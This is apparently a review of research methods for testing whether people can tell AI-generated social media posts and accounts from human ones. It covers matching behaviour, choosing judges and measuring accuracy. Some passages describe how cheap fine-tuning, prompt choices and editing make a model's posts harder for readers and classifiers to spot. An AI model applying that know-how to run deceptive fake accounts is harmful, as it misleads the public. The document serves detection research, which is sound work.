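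Across two experiments, the 1,122 participants picked out the AI post in 58.6 per cent of the pairs, about what they would score if they could tell the difference in one pair in six and guessed on the rest. They did best with posts from TikTok and worst with posts from X. They also tended to judge negative posts as human and positive ones as AI, which may work well enough in a political argument but would fail on a forum where people write mostly positive posts.

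Daniel Gayo-Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, criticised the study in comments to SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026). His main objection is that the researchers knew models had written the generated posts but only presumed that people had written the others. An account might have been automated, or its human owner might have used AI. He calls the use of Botometer to rule out automated accounts "tremendously problematic" and cites three critical studies of such tools, published between 2020 and 2022. Even a perfect Botometer would not show whether an account's owner had used AI, because people who write with AI still run their own accounts.

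The timing supports his objection, because ChatGPT had been available for well over a year by the 2024 debate, so a post's date could not guarantee that a person wrote it. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) analysed real posts from the same election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content. Using tweets from before 2022 would have avoided this problem, but they could not have been about this debate.

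How much the objection matters depends on how many of the 696 posts were mislabelled. Turning the formula round gives the accuracy that judges would have had with clean material:

| Share of "human" posts that were generated | Accuracy with clean material |
|---|---|
| None | 58.6% |
| 10% | 59.6% |
| 25% | 61.5% |
| 50% | 67.2% |

Gayo-Avello is right that the ground truth is uncertain, but it would take an implausible amount of contamination to make these participants good detectors. For their true accuracy to be 75 per cent, about two-thirds of the supposedly human posts would have had to be written by AI. If 10 per cent were, true accuracy would be only 65 per cent, even assuming that judges picked the mislabelled post as the AI's in every contaminated pair and so were always marked wrong. Contamination is a bigger problem for finer comparisons. If AI-written posts were more common among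 the supposedly human posts from X than among those from TikTok, part of the gap between the two platforms would come from mislabelling.

He also argues that a case for automatic filters doesn't need to show that readers fail to recognise AI text, since people use spam filters because spam is a nuisance, not because they can't recognise it. That seems fair, but the 58.6 per cent is still directly relevant to whether readers can protect themselves where there is no filter.

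### Choosing a model and a prompt

Researchers can be certain which accounts are generated, but their choices also determine how convincing those accounts are. A weak model with a careless prompt makes the judges' task easy. In *Who Said That?* (2023), two people who knew ChatGPT and similar systems well accurately sorted 100 generated and 100 human answers from a dataset named after Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The researchers thought that people had learned to recognise AI text since late 2022. Two judges are too few to establish that, and the models of 2023 wrote in a more recognisable style than many later ones.

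A newer or larger model isn't necessarily harder to spot. In the study of altered LinkedIn posts, participants recognised 48.9 per cent of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 37.2 per cent of those altered by Gemma3:4b, a far smaller model that can run on a laptop. The stronger model may have changed more of the human original. In the Notre Dame experiment on Mastodon, Llama 2 also did no worse than the larger models. A test of one model therefore doesn't show how well people would detect another.

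The prompt also affects how often people recognise generated text. When it simply asked the model to refine the LinkedIn post, participants recognised the result as AI-generated 38.7 per cent of the time. The figure was 48.6 per cent when the prompt told the model to add an idea of its own, and 44.6 per cent when it told the model not to sound like AI, which is still higher than for the plain request. Researchers who ask a model to sound human may therefore not get the text that is hardest to detect.

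The model's source material also matters. In much of the earlier research, models paraphrased real posts, which keeps the subject the same but is probably not how a propaganda campaign would work. Dawkins and colleagues tried that and two alternatives. In one, the model saw a human tweet and wrote ten different tweets with the same meaning. In the other, GPT-4o first summarised a human tweet's topic and stance, and a model then wrote a casual tweet from the summary alone. This last method is closest to what an operator with a message to spread would do. It also gives every generated tweet a human counterpart with the same topic and stance, so judges can't succeed merely by noticing that certain topics are more common in generated tweets.

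### Fine-tuning

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on more examples, here ordinary tweets, until it writes more like them. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, on either 800 or 2,000 tweets from 2019 about various subjects. Fine-tuning cost between three cents and 26 dollars per model and took between ten minutes and three hours. They wanted to know what a moderately competent propagandist could do cheaply, so they did not try more sophisticated ways to evade detection.

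The researchers' comparison of GPT-4o's tweets with human ones, before and after fine-tuning, shows what the training changed. Each feature is scored from −1 to +1. Zero means neither set of tweets tends to have more of the feature, and +1 would mean every generated tweet had more of it than every human tweet.

| Feature | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | +0.92 | +0.05 |
| Length | +0.60 | +0.08 |
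| Contractions | +0.39 | −0.02 |
| Hashtags | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | +0.11 |

Before fine-tuning, the model wrote long tweets full of emojis and rarely addressed anyone. Afterwards, most of the differences from real tweets had almost disappeared, but the model went from using too many hashtags to using too few.

The researchers then recruited 250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label tweets as human or AI-generated. In one study, the AI tweets came from ordinary GPT-4o, and the judges were right 61.2 per cent of the time after unreliable answers were removed. In the other, the AI tweets came from the version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets, and the judges were right 53.9 per cent of the time. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0007).

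The 61.2 per cent is in some ways the more surprising figure. With an emoji score as extreme as +0.92, a judge who only counted emojis and knew what cutoff to use would have classified at least 85 per cent of such tweets correctly. If the tweets in the human study were typical of the collection, most judges either didn't notice this clue or didn't trust it. The judges' accuracy still fell by seven points after fine-tuning removed it, so they must have been relying partly on other clues that fine-tuning also removed.

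Human readers scored 53.9 per cent on the fine-tuned tweets, which over 3,360 judgments is probably a little better than guessing. Dawkins and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in calling these tweets essentially undetectable to human readers, though accuracy that low is still no use for policing a platform. The way the tweets were generated also made a large difference to detection by software. A classifier trained for the purpose scored 99.9 per cent on tweets GPT-4o wrote from a topic summary, 86.7 per cent when the model had a human tweet as an example, and 71.6 per cent after fine-tuning.

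This experiment used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its accuracy figures describe an old model. The method is still cheap, though, so a test of a chatbot in its default style gives an upper estimate of how well readers would do against someone willing to spend 26 dollars.

### Hand-picking the best outputs

Someone usually reviews the generated posts before judges see them. Removing a post that begins with an apology for being a language model is hardly controversial. The problem is that the same person may also remove posts that are dull, contain three emojis in a row, or sound out of character, such as one in which a bus driver praises his "vibrant community".

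Suppose that a third of a model's posts contain a slip that every judge would spot, and that judges guess at random on all other posts, including the real ones. Their hit rate is 67 per cent, their false alarm rate is 50 per cent, and their accuracy is 58 per cent. If the researcher deletes the posts with slips before the test, accuracy drops to 50 per cent. The model has not improved, but the test now measures the researcher's editing as well as the model's writing.

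Whether researchers should hand-pick or edit the generated posts depends on what they want to know. Someone who runs ten fake accounts can read every post before it goes out, so a test with edited posts represents that threat well. An operator with thousands of accounts can't do this by hand, but could have a second model choose the best of several drafts, in which case the test should use the same automatic selection. Hand-picking doesn't suit a test of a simulation, because the simulated society contains every user the model produced, including those a researcher would have left out.

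Selection can also happen before the model writes anything. In the election experiments with 13 models, the researchers chose the subjects and the MPs named in the prompts to minimise refusals. This was sensible, since a refusal can't deceive anyone, but it means that the results cover requests the models were willing to carry out. A propagandist working on a different subject might have met more refusals. Readers need to know how many outputs the researchers generated, how many they discarded and by what rule, because a score near chance may result as much from discarding outputs as from the model's ability.

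### Which accounts a result can speak for

To make a claim about the users of X, a researcher would need a roughly random sample of them. Almost nobody uses one, because it would include many accounts with no posts, which judges can't assess. Researchers instead choose people who post often, in English, about a particular subject, and who pass the study's check that they are human. The results cover only people of that kind. In the Georgetown study, even the overall figure of 58.6 per cent depends on the mix of platforms. With the same participants, a larger share of TikTok posts would probably have raised it and a larger share of X posts would probably have lowered it.

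Researchers can't draw a random sample of generated accounts because nobody has a list of them. Dawkins and colleagues observe that a researcher who wanted to collect AI text from a real platform would first have to tell it apart from human text, which is the problem she set out to study. Fake accounts that a platform has already exposed don't represent the rest, since they are the ones that got caught. Averaging over many models doesn't help much either. If 13 models contribute equally to a test, the average would be representative only if propagandists used all 13 equally often, when in practice they would settle on whichever worked best and was cheap enough.

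For the question of deception, the most informative single figure is the result for the best forgery an ordinary operator could afford, because one method that fools readers shows that deception is possible, even if many others fail. The 54 per cent from the fine-tuning experiment is useful for this reason, although it covers only single English tweets on eleven disputed subjects. A researcher who wants to justify a simulation needs a narrower result. She has to test the same model, with the same prompts and settings she will use in the simulation, against real users from the community she means to simulate, and she has to include the bad outputs.

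## How are real and generated accounts matched in behaviour?

An account's behaviour type is what it mainly does and how often. Some accounts mostly publish their own thoughts, some mostly argue under other people's posts, and some repost all day and write almost nothing. If the real and generated accounts in a test have different mixes of these types, judges can score well from behaviour alone, without using any clues in the writing. Researchers therefore try to match the accounts, choosing real and generated ones that differ as little as possible except in authorship.

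### How a difference in behaviour distorts the score

Suppose a researcher has 100 real accounts, of which 30 mainly reply and 70 mainly repost. Her 100 generated accounts all reply, because she told the model to answer other people's posts. A judge who labels every replier "generated" and every reposter "real" would be right about all 100 generated accounts and the 70 real reposters, which is 170 out of 200, or 85 per cent. But the judge has learned nothing about authorship, and would label both a real replier and a generated replier "generated".

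If there are equal numbers of real and generated accounts, and a share *r* of the real ones behave like the generated ones, Carla's rule has an accuracy of 1 − *r*/2. This falls to 50 per cent only when all the real accounts are repliers too.

The same mismatch can also make judges score very poorly. Some people take constant reposting as a sign of a bot. A judge who called every reposter "generated" and every replier "real" would be wrong about all the generated accounts and right only about the 30 real repliers, for an accuracy of 15 per cent. Researchers therefore can't correct for the mismatch by assuming that the true score is a bit lower than the measured one.

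Looking at the repliers separately isn't enough either. Carla is right about 100 of the 130 in the test, or 77 per cent, only because most of them are generated. Her hit rate and false alarm rate among them are both 100 per cent, which shows that she can't tell real repliers from generated ones. With equal numbers of each, her accuracy would be 50 per cent.

### How much real users vary

The invented mix of 30 repliers and 70 reposters is plausible. In Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (2021), original posts made up 14 per cent of tweets from the most active quarter of users, retweets made up 49 per cent, and most of the rest were replies. A model that only writes original posts would behave very differently from these users.

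The mix of replies and other tweets also changes with how much someone posts. Search Engine Journal, reporting on Pew's research in 2022, said replies made up 51 per cent of tweets by "lurkers", who rarely tweet, and 30 per cent of tweets by more active users. A researcher who picks busy accounts so that judges have something to read therefore also picks people whose tweets include a smaller share of replies.

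The mix of original posts and reshares also differs between platforms. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) finds that original posts were the most common activity on Bluesky around its public launch, whereas resharing was more common on Twitter. Twitter figures from 2021 would be a poor guide to Bluesky, and probably to X today, so researchers should measure the mix on the platform they are testing.

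*BluePrint* (Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues, 2025) supplies this sort of data for Bluesky. It covers 6.8 million actions by 236,331 users around the 2025 Canadian election and sorts the users into 25 groups. Original posts made up 68 per cent of the recorded actions in one group and 22 per cent in another, where most of the remaining actions were follows and likes.

Despite their name, these "behavioral personas" group users by the wording of their posts, quotes and reposts, not by their type of behaviour. The resulting groups include sports fans and scientists. A sports fan who only replies and one who only reposts could easily end up in the same group. A researcher could use the groups to match topics but would still have to sort the users by what they did.

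### A procedure for matching

1. Define the types before any judge sees an account. *Comparing User Activity on X and Mastodon* (2025) has a simple scheme in which a share passes on somebody else's post, a reply answers one, and an original post does neither. It also records each user's proportion of replies, total posts and active days. A researcher could call an account a replier if more than half its posts are replies, then divide the repliers into light and heavy users.
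2. Sort the real accounts by these rules. Leave out those with too few posts, since a single extra reply can change the type of an account that has posted four times.
3. Generate accounts to the same quotas. If the real sample has 30 repliers and 70 reposters, the generated sample needs 30 and 70 too.
4. Check the balance using what the generated accounts actually did. A model that has instructions to post twice a day may post six times.
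5. Report the hit rate and false alarm rate within each type, as well as the overall accuracy.

Researchers often use a significance test to check whether real and generated accounts behave alike, which can mislead. *MOSAIC* (2025), a simulation of how content spreads, compared 204 people with 204 agents, each based on one of those people, as they reacted to the same posts. The people gave 2.17 more likes per post and the agents wrote 1.87 more comments, but neither difference was statistically significant. The paper concludes that the agents closely mirrored the people. However, the result for likes (t = 1.33) is compatible with people giving anywhere from about one fewer like per post than the agents to five more, so it doesn't show whether the two groups were alike. Researchers should look at the size of the difference and its margin of error, because almost any difference will be "not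 significant" if the sample is small enough.

A researcher can test whether a simple computer program can identify the generated accounts without their text, using only details such as the number of posts, their average length and the share of replies. If it does clearly better than chance on accounts that weren't used to train it, judges could in principle use the same details to tell the accounts apart.

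The last step matters because overall accuracy depends on the mix of account types, even when the judges and the model stay the same. Reposters are likely to be the hardest to judge, since other people wrote most of the words on their accounts. If judges correctly classify 70 per cent of repliers and 50 per cent of reposters, a test with 30 repliers for every 70 reposters gives an overall accuracy of 56 per cent. With the proportions reversed, overall accuracy is 64 per cent.

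### Other clues to match or hide

Differences other than behaviour type can also reveal whether an account is real or generated. Some are easy to remove once the researcher has thought of them.

| Clue | How it can reveal the answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The model sticks to the subject in its prompt, while people wander | Use the same subjects in the same proportions |
| Activity level | Real accounts have thousands of posts, generated ones have twenty | Match posts per day and show equal numbers |
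| Post length | Chatbots tend to write more | Match the spread of word counts |
| Date | Only the real accounts mention recent events | Use the same period and tell the model the news |
| Language | Some people switch between languages | Apply the same language rule to both |
| Pictures | Real users post photographs, a text model doesn't | Hide pictures or supply them for both |
| Like counts | Nobody has had a chance to like an unpublished post | Hide the counts |
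| Usernames | The model's invented names follow a pattern | Draw new names for both from one list |

Judges may also recognise a name, a particular risk with verified public figures, whom Rossi and colleagues used as their real accounts.

Some differences between real and generated posts come from how researchers gathered the real ones. Dawkins and colleagues took many of their human tweets from collections that other researchers had built by searching for hashtags. Every human tweet about feminism therefore contained at least one of five hashtags, such as #Feminism or #WomenAgainstFeminism, while many generated tweets did not. Software could separate the two almost trivially, though the difference had nothing to do with how people and models write.

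Each generated tweet had a human counterpart, so the researchers could match them pair by pair. If the human tweet met one of the search conditions, the generated tweet had to meet it too, or they dropped both. Of the original 11,000 pairs, 8,230 remained for ordinary GPT-4o and 7,190 for the version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets. Some of the pairs were lost because the model had refused to write the tweet.

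### Matching too much

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and remove the differences the test is meant to detect. She might keep only the real accounts that resemble the generated ones, or delete whatever the model does badly. Judges will then do poorly because few differences remain.

Matching real and generated accounts on tone can remove clues that judges would otherwise use, such as swearing. Dawkins and colleagues found swear words in about 3.5 per cent of their human tweets and hardly any in those from ordinary chatbots. This clue is almost useless to a judge who sees a single tweet. But if judges see fifty tweets per account, and swearing is spread evenly across people, about 83 per cent of the real accounts will contain at least one swear word. If the model never swears, a judge who labels every account without swearing "generated" will score about 92 per cent. A researcher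 who drops the real accounts that swear, to match the tone, reduces that score to 50 per cent without improving the model.

After fine-tuning, the models swore about as often as people. Someone making fake accounts can therefore remove the difference in swearing by improving the model, which is a legitimate way for the test to become harder.

Dawkins and colleagues did delete one kind of clue themselves. Their fine-tuned models were bad at producing links and mentions of other users, so the researchers removed both from all the tweets, human and generated. The trained classifier's 71.6 per cent on tweets from the fine-tuned GPT-4o comes from this edited text. With links and mentions left in, it scored 79.2 per cent. (For ordinary GPT-4o the deletion made almost no difference.)

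They wanted to study the models' language, and they argue that a competent propagandist could add suitable links and mentions in a separate step. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The lower figure therefore applies to a propagandist who can add suitable links and mentions, which their own models had not managed to do.

*SimSpark* matched real and generated accounts too closely in some respects and not closely enough in others. The study recruited 20 real users and had GPT-4 play 20 agents, each with a daily routine and a set of social media habits. Each judge saw two days of posts, likes, replies and follows from five real users and five agents. Judges identified accounts correctly about 57 per cent of the time.

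Because the agents produced only text, the researchers favoured real users who tended to post original text and ignored image-based posts. They also hid names, times and locations. Hiding names protected people's privacy, but without times, participants couldn't see whether an account posted steadily through the night. These choices probably made the agents harder to spot.

Other choices made the agents easier to spot. The real users were all between 18 and 28, while the agents came from various age groups, so a post about grandchildren would have reliably identified an agent. Judges also read a reason for every action, which no platform shows its users. The real users had given their reasons in interviews, while GPT-4 generated the agents' reasons. It is hard to say whether the 57 per cent is too high or too low.

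### When a difference is part of the realism

In the two easier *SimSpark* experiments, the researchers removed either the daily routines or the social media habits, and judges' accuracy rose to 68 and 67 per cent. Without routines, one agent followed a heartfelt prayer about a shooting with "Happy coding everyone!" Without habits, some agents posted more than ten times a day and repeated themselves word for word. (The improvement is less certain than the paper suggests. With 25 judges in each group, its F statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.08 and 0.20, instead of the 0.034 and 0.048 it reports.)

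Posting frequency was part of the realism the researchers wanted to test in that experiment. Matching the number of posts per day would have prevented judges from noticing the agents that posted too often. In a test of writing style, differences in posting frequency would have been a confounding factor.

A researcher can usually decide whether a difference between real and generated accounts is a nuisance or part of the realism being tested by asking what caused it and whether it would remain when someone used the accounts for their intended purpose. Missing likes are a nuisance because the researcher never published the generated posts. Posting ten times a day is part of the realism if the simulated users decide for themselves when to post. Bad links might count as either, because a propagandist could fix them by hand, but they are a serious fault in a simulation of how news spreads.

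Carla's 85 per cent can be read in the same way. If she wants to know whether the text sounds human, the score doesn't help, and she should match the types of post. If she wants to know whether her simulated community resembles a real one, the absence of reposts is an important failure, and matching would hide it. If she is studying deception, the score's relevance depends on how an operator would run the accounts. If the fake accounts on a platform only replied, users would have some reason to be warier of accounts that do the same. A researcher interested in more than the wording should therefore run the matched test and then a second one without matching the generated accounts' behaviour.

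The results in *BluePrint* show why the second test is needed. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues showed people pairs of posts, one real and one generated, and asked which one a person had written. People were right 71.9 per cent of the time when the generated post came from the strongest model without special training, but only 56.0 per cent when it came from the best model trained on the Bluesky data.

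The researchers also had the models predict what a user would do after reading a thread, such as liking a post, replying to it or following its author. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Qwen 2.5, the small model they trained, scored 0.33 before training and 0.34 or 0.35 afterwards, depending on the method. Training made the posts much harder to recognise as AI-generated but barely improved the predictions, a difference that can't be measured by a test that shows only posts.

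Matching can also happen while the text is being generated. *CARD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates Reddit discussions about credit cards, planning each one from a real thread on a similar question. The plan sets the number of comments, who replies to whom, and the length, tone and stance of each comment. The system then compares all its discussions with the real ones on measures such as politeness and disagreement, and rewrites the comments that contribute most to any mismatch. It works on one measure at a time until two statistical tests no longer show a difference or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

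Copying patterns of behaviour from real threads would be a good way to prepare material for human judges, who could then concentrate on the wording. The resulting match is weaker evidence that a simulation is accurate. If the generated customers disagree as often as real ones, that is largely because the system copied the rate of disagreement. Yu and colleagues hope researchers will use such discussions to study changes to fees and rewards, but the system would have no real thread to copy for a card that doesn't exist yet.

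### The Collective Turing Test

Bouleimen and colleagues' experiment held more features fixed than any of those above. They chose 16 Reddit posts on eight subjects, including food, health and sport, and collected the first comments a logged-in user would see under each. The discussions dated from December 2023, after both models' training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them.

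The researchers kept the structure of each discussion but had GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 70B replace every human comment with one of about the same length. They used a fresh copy of the model for each comment and gave it the post and the comments generated so far. They prompted it to include some typos, often leave off the final full stop and avoid openly agreeing with people. The human and generated versions had the same invented usernames and profile pictures, so the judges had to rely on the text alone.

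In May 2025, people recruited through Prolific saw the two versions side by side and tried to pick the human one. The final data contain 1,205 judgments by 203 people who passed the attention checks. A technical fault had removed the two posts about films, leaving 14. Participants were right 61 per cent of the time overall, 66 per cent against GPT-4o and 56 per cent against Llama. The difference between the models was statistically significant, and the researchers had predicted its direction. They suggest that Llama's training data included more social media text and that GPT-4o's training as a commercial chatbot made its writing more polished, but the experiment didn't test either explanation.

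They had also expected longer discussions to be easier to judge. Judges saw the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments, and there was no clear overall effect of length (p = 0.36). Only the eight-comment discussions differed significantly from those with a single comment. The researchers' statistical model implies the following accuracies for a typical judge:

| Comments shown | Against GPT-4o | Against Llama 3 70B |
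|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 49% |
| 8 | 75% | 66% |
| 16 | 66% | 55% |

Bouleimen and colleagues say that performance approached chance at 16 comments, perhaps because people lost concentration. This description fits the results for Llama but not for GPT-4o. Only one length stands out, so the rise and fall in performance may not be a real pattern.

The lack of a clear effect doesn't contradict the earlier calculation about Anna. Her fifty posts all came from one account, while a longer Reddit thread mostly adds other people's comments and takes more effort to read.

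Bouleimen and colleagues looked at the explanations of the 58 people who had been right at least 80 per cent of the time. Most mentioned style, but 14 per cent said that the AI comments were too long or wordy, even though the word counts had been matched. The researchers suspect that the AI comments conveyed less in the same number of words.

The matching makes the 61 per cent a fairly clean measure of whether the wording sounds human. It also means the models never decided whether to comment, whom to answer or how much to write, because real Reddit users had already made those decisions. Much of the collective behaviour in the generated discussions was therefore human, although the paper presents the experiment as a test of how well models mimic such behaviour.

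The experiment also did not test personas, because every copy of the model had the same instruction to act as a typical Reddit user, with no assigned age, job or opinions. Bouleimen and colleagues propose trying distinct personas next, which might produce more personal stories and fiercer arguments, and would let judges check whether each character stays consistent.

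## Who should the judges be, and does expertise help?

Bouleimen and colleagues recruited their 203 judges on Prolific, so the 61 per cent figure applies to people who take paid studies online. Reddit moderators, or people who edit chatbot prose for a living, might have scored quite differently on the same discussions.

A judge can be an expert in at least four ways. She may have spent years on the platform and know how people behave there. She may know the topic, and notice when a supposed cyclist gets the gears wrong. She may use language models every day and recognise patterns in their output. Or she may investigate fake accounts for a living, normally with evidence that a test leaves out, such as which accounts log in from the same place. A judge may have one kind of expertise without the others, as when a cycling coach has never used ChatGPT.

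### Which judges for which question

| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable judges |
|---|---|
| Would the accounts deceive the public? | A broad sample of the platform's users, without training |
| Would they deceive a particular community? | Members of that community |
| Can anyone tell the writing apart? | People who write with language models often, ideally after practice with feedback |
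| Would a platform's staff catch them? | Those staff, with their usual tools |

A researcher who wants to show that her simulated cyclists are realistic should recruit cyclists as judges, along with some people who know chatbot prose well. If judges with neither kind of knowledge fail to spot the personas, that is weak evidence of realism. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), which tested text in general, used 19 judges who were all researchers working on language models and who read text in their native language. The aim was to estimate the upper limit of human ability, so their scores would be a poor guide to the public's.

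Most studies use whoever is easiest to recruit. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 Czech speakers, mostly from a university's volunteer pool. Their average age was 24, and all but six had a degree. Crowdworkers can be just as unusual. Of the 225 recruited for the platform experiment in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, 84 per cent were men and 97 per cent had a degree. Crowdworkers are also practised at rating things quickly, because they earn more that way. Colleagues are the worst choice for a test of whether the public can be deceived, because they may know which model the researcher used and what she hopes to find.

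These samples mostly leave out older people, people with little schooling and people reading in a second language, whom fraudsters might prefer to target. How much this distorts the results is uncertain. For one experiment in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman recruited a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. No demographic group did better than the others, but hardly anyone did well, so there was little room for differences to appear.

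### Experience with the platform

Kenny et al. (2022), in *Duped by Bots*, found that regular users of a social network were worse than other people at spotting its fake accounts, though they might be expected to be better. They showed 113 American crowdworkers the profiles of 50 Twitter accounts that had been active in politics during the 2018 midterm elections. Each profile included a picture, a description, follower numbers and a tweet. Half of the accounts were probably bots.

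The judges had some ability to tell bots from people but were reluctant to call any account a bot. The coefficients in the paper's statistical model imply that a typical judge would call an account a bot about 24 per cent of the time if it had the lowest possible bot score and about 37 per cent of the time if it had the highest. Judges who reported more experience of social media were less sensitive to differences in bot score. Kenny et al. suggest that frequent users may have convinced themselves that they can recognise bots because nobody tells them when they are wrong.

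Another possible explanation is that experienced users lost marks for noticing things that the scoring programs missed. The study took its bot scores from two computer programs, Botometer and Bot-hunter, so "sensitivity" here means agreement with those programs. There is some evidence that the scores were accurate, at least for the clearest cases. About a year later, Twitter had suspended seven of the 13 accounts with scores above 75 per cent and none of those below 25 per cent. Even so, the result is a correlation among 113 people, who described their own experience and judged bots that predate ChatGPT.

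The five-day platform experiment doesn't establish whether using a platform helps people spot bots. It scored judges by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge catches most of the bots and accuses few real people. Twitter users scored 0.50 and non-users 0.35, but Reddit users scored 0.28 and non-users 0.54. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with only 86 active judges, the study could have missed quite a large effect. In 2022, Kats and Sharif tested 297 users of seven social networks. These users also struggled to classify accounts, and some confused bots with other things altogether. Using a platform doesn't seem to make someone a good judge, though a test of deception still needs ordinary users.

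### Knowledge of the topic

Knowing a topic can change how much people trust what they read without making them better at telling real text from generated text. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), people from South Africa and elsewhere judged true news about South Africa and false stories written by GPT-4o. The South Africans were better at recognising the true stories but worse at spotting the false ones, because they trusted both kinds more. The test also couldn't separate spotting false stories from spotting AI writing, since every generated story was false and every human one was true. A South African who knew that an event had never happened could reject the story without noticing its style.

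On the experimental platform, where bots argued about American health care and taxes, native English speakers scored 0.52 and non-native speakers 0.15. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles* suggests that the native speakers may have known more about the issues, which is plausible, but the figures need checking. If the scores are simple averages, weighting them by group size should give the same overall score for every comparison, because each involves the same 86 people. The result is 0.45 for men and women and for Twitter users and non-users, but only 0.36 for native and non-native speakers.

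In a study of 1,054 people judging news, Loth and colleagues found that those who said they were more familiar with fake news were more accurate about whether a machine had written an item (r = .35), which they call an effect of domain expertise. That correlation would account for about 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy. But machines had written about 98 per cent of the items, so a judge who suspected everything would have been right nearly every time. People who know a lot about fake news may simply be more suspicious. To find out, the researchers would need enough human-written items to measure how often the same people mistook human writing for machine writing.

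The number of judgments is also puzzling. Loth and colleagues say each person judged at least five items, which would make at least 5,270 judgments, but they analyse only 2,318.

### Frequent use of language models

The strongest evidence that expertise helps comes from a very small group of people. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to judge whether articles were written by a person or by AI. They read 60 articles, 30 from American newspapers and magazines and 30 that GPT-4o had written to the same headlines. Of the first five freelancers, four rarely or never wrote with language models and did little better than guessing. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost perfect. One excellent score out of five could be luck, so the researchers recruited four more people with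 a similar background, and all four did about as well.

The five experts had an average hit rate of 93 per cent and a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, without training or feedback. The other four had a hit rate of 57 per cent and a false alarm rate of 52 per cent, yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, compared with the experts' 4.4. The experts then judged four more batches of 60 articles, some by other models and some that a model had reworded to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles in all five batches.

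The experts knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", while the non-experts suspected any fancy word. The non-experts also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true. The experts used language models for work such as editing and copywriting, so part of their advantage may come from reading closely for a living. The study can't separate that from the effect of their familiarity with chatbots.

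Milička and colleagues found no such advantage. Their participants saw pairs of Czech passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and how often they used AI did not predict how well they told the two apart. The two findings are compatible because someone can use a chatbot every day for recipes and code without paying attention to its prose. Russell and colleagues' unsuccessful judges included people who used language models for things other than writing. It is therefore better to screen judges by how often they write or edit with a language model than by how often they use one for any purpose.

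Neither result applies directly to social media. Russell and colleagues say they can't make claims about posts, and many of their experts' clues, such as a predictable structure or a vaguely optimistic ending, don't appear in a twenty-word tweet. The crowdworkers who judged single tweets for Dawkins and colleagues scored 61 per cent against ordinary GPT-4o, and these studies don't show that experts would have reached 95 per cent. Fifty such tweets contain about as many words as a long article, so the experts' skill should carry over better to whole accounts than to single posts. They might still struggle against a model fine-tuned on tweets, because it would no longer write like the chatbots they know.

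Their skill can also go out of date. One of the five experts caught between 87 and 100 per cent of the generated articles in the first three batches. This person caught only 17 per cent of the articles from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none once the model was instructed to write more like a human. The other four coped well with the change. Models have changed a lot since then, so researchers who want to use expert judges need to test them on current models.

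### Moderators, and whose profiles they suspect

There is less evidence about people who look for fake accounts professionally. In the closest study, *It's Trying Too Hard to Look Real*, Mink, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 695 people to act as moderators and say whether LinkedIn profiles were computer-generated. About 18 per cent had moderated content before, and they were not detectably more or less suspicious than the rest. But moderating a forum for a few months is very different from investigating fake accounts full-time, and the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

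Their main interest was in false alarms. All the profiles belonged to real people, who had agreed to their use, but participants thought that 41 per cent were artificial. That is not an estimate of the normal false alarm rate, because the researchers deliberately encouraged participants to expect fakes. What matters is how the suspicion varied with the owner of the profile and with how much of it people saw:

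| Owner of the profile | Picture and name only | Whole profile | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 28.4% | 36.3% | 44.3% |
| Black men | 34.3% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| White women | 41.9% | 41.6% | 43.0% |
| White men | 43.6% | 45.8% | 44.5% |

Participants who saw only a picture and a name suspected white people's profiles of being AI-generated clearly more often than Black people's. Some reasoned that AI is bad at generating Black faces and hair, so a good picture of a Black person was probably real. The differences were smaller when participants saw whole profiles, with only the gap between Black women and white men statistically significant, and disappeared when they saw only the text.

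When judges saw only a picture and a name, they suspected 33 per cent of profiles whose owners shared their race and gender, compared with 38 per cent of the others. The difference was not significant when they saw the whole profile or only the text.

These biases can distort a discrimination test if the faces differ between the two kinds of account. Suppose all the real accounts showed white men, all the generated ones showed Black women, and judges went by the picture alone. At the rates in the table, they would call 28 per cent of the generated accounts and 44 per cent of the real ones "generated". Their accuracy would be 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing, even though their answers had nothing to do with the posts. Researchers who show faces therefore need the same mix of faces for both kinds of account, and should report who the judges were.

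Politics has a similar effect. In *Duped by Bots*, judges were more likely to call an account a bot if its politics differed from their own. It is less clear whether they were also better at spotting bots with different politics, because the abstract reports greater sensitivity for accounts with opposing views, while the discussion reports it for accounts with similar views. If most of the judges in a test are liberal students, they may be more suspicious of conservative accounts, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

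### Why untrained judges make the same mistakes

In six experiments, Jakesch and colleagues showed 4,600 people self-descriptions from Airbnb hosts, freelancers and users of a dating site, along with imitations by versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on such profiles. In the three main experiments, participants correctly identified the source 50 to 52 per cent of the time. The models are long out of date, but the analysis of participants' mistakes is still useful.

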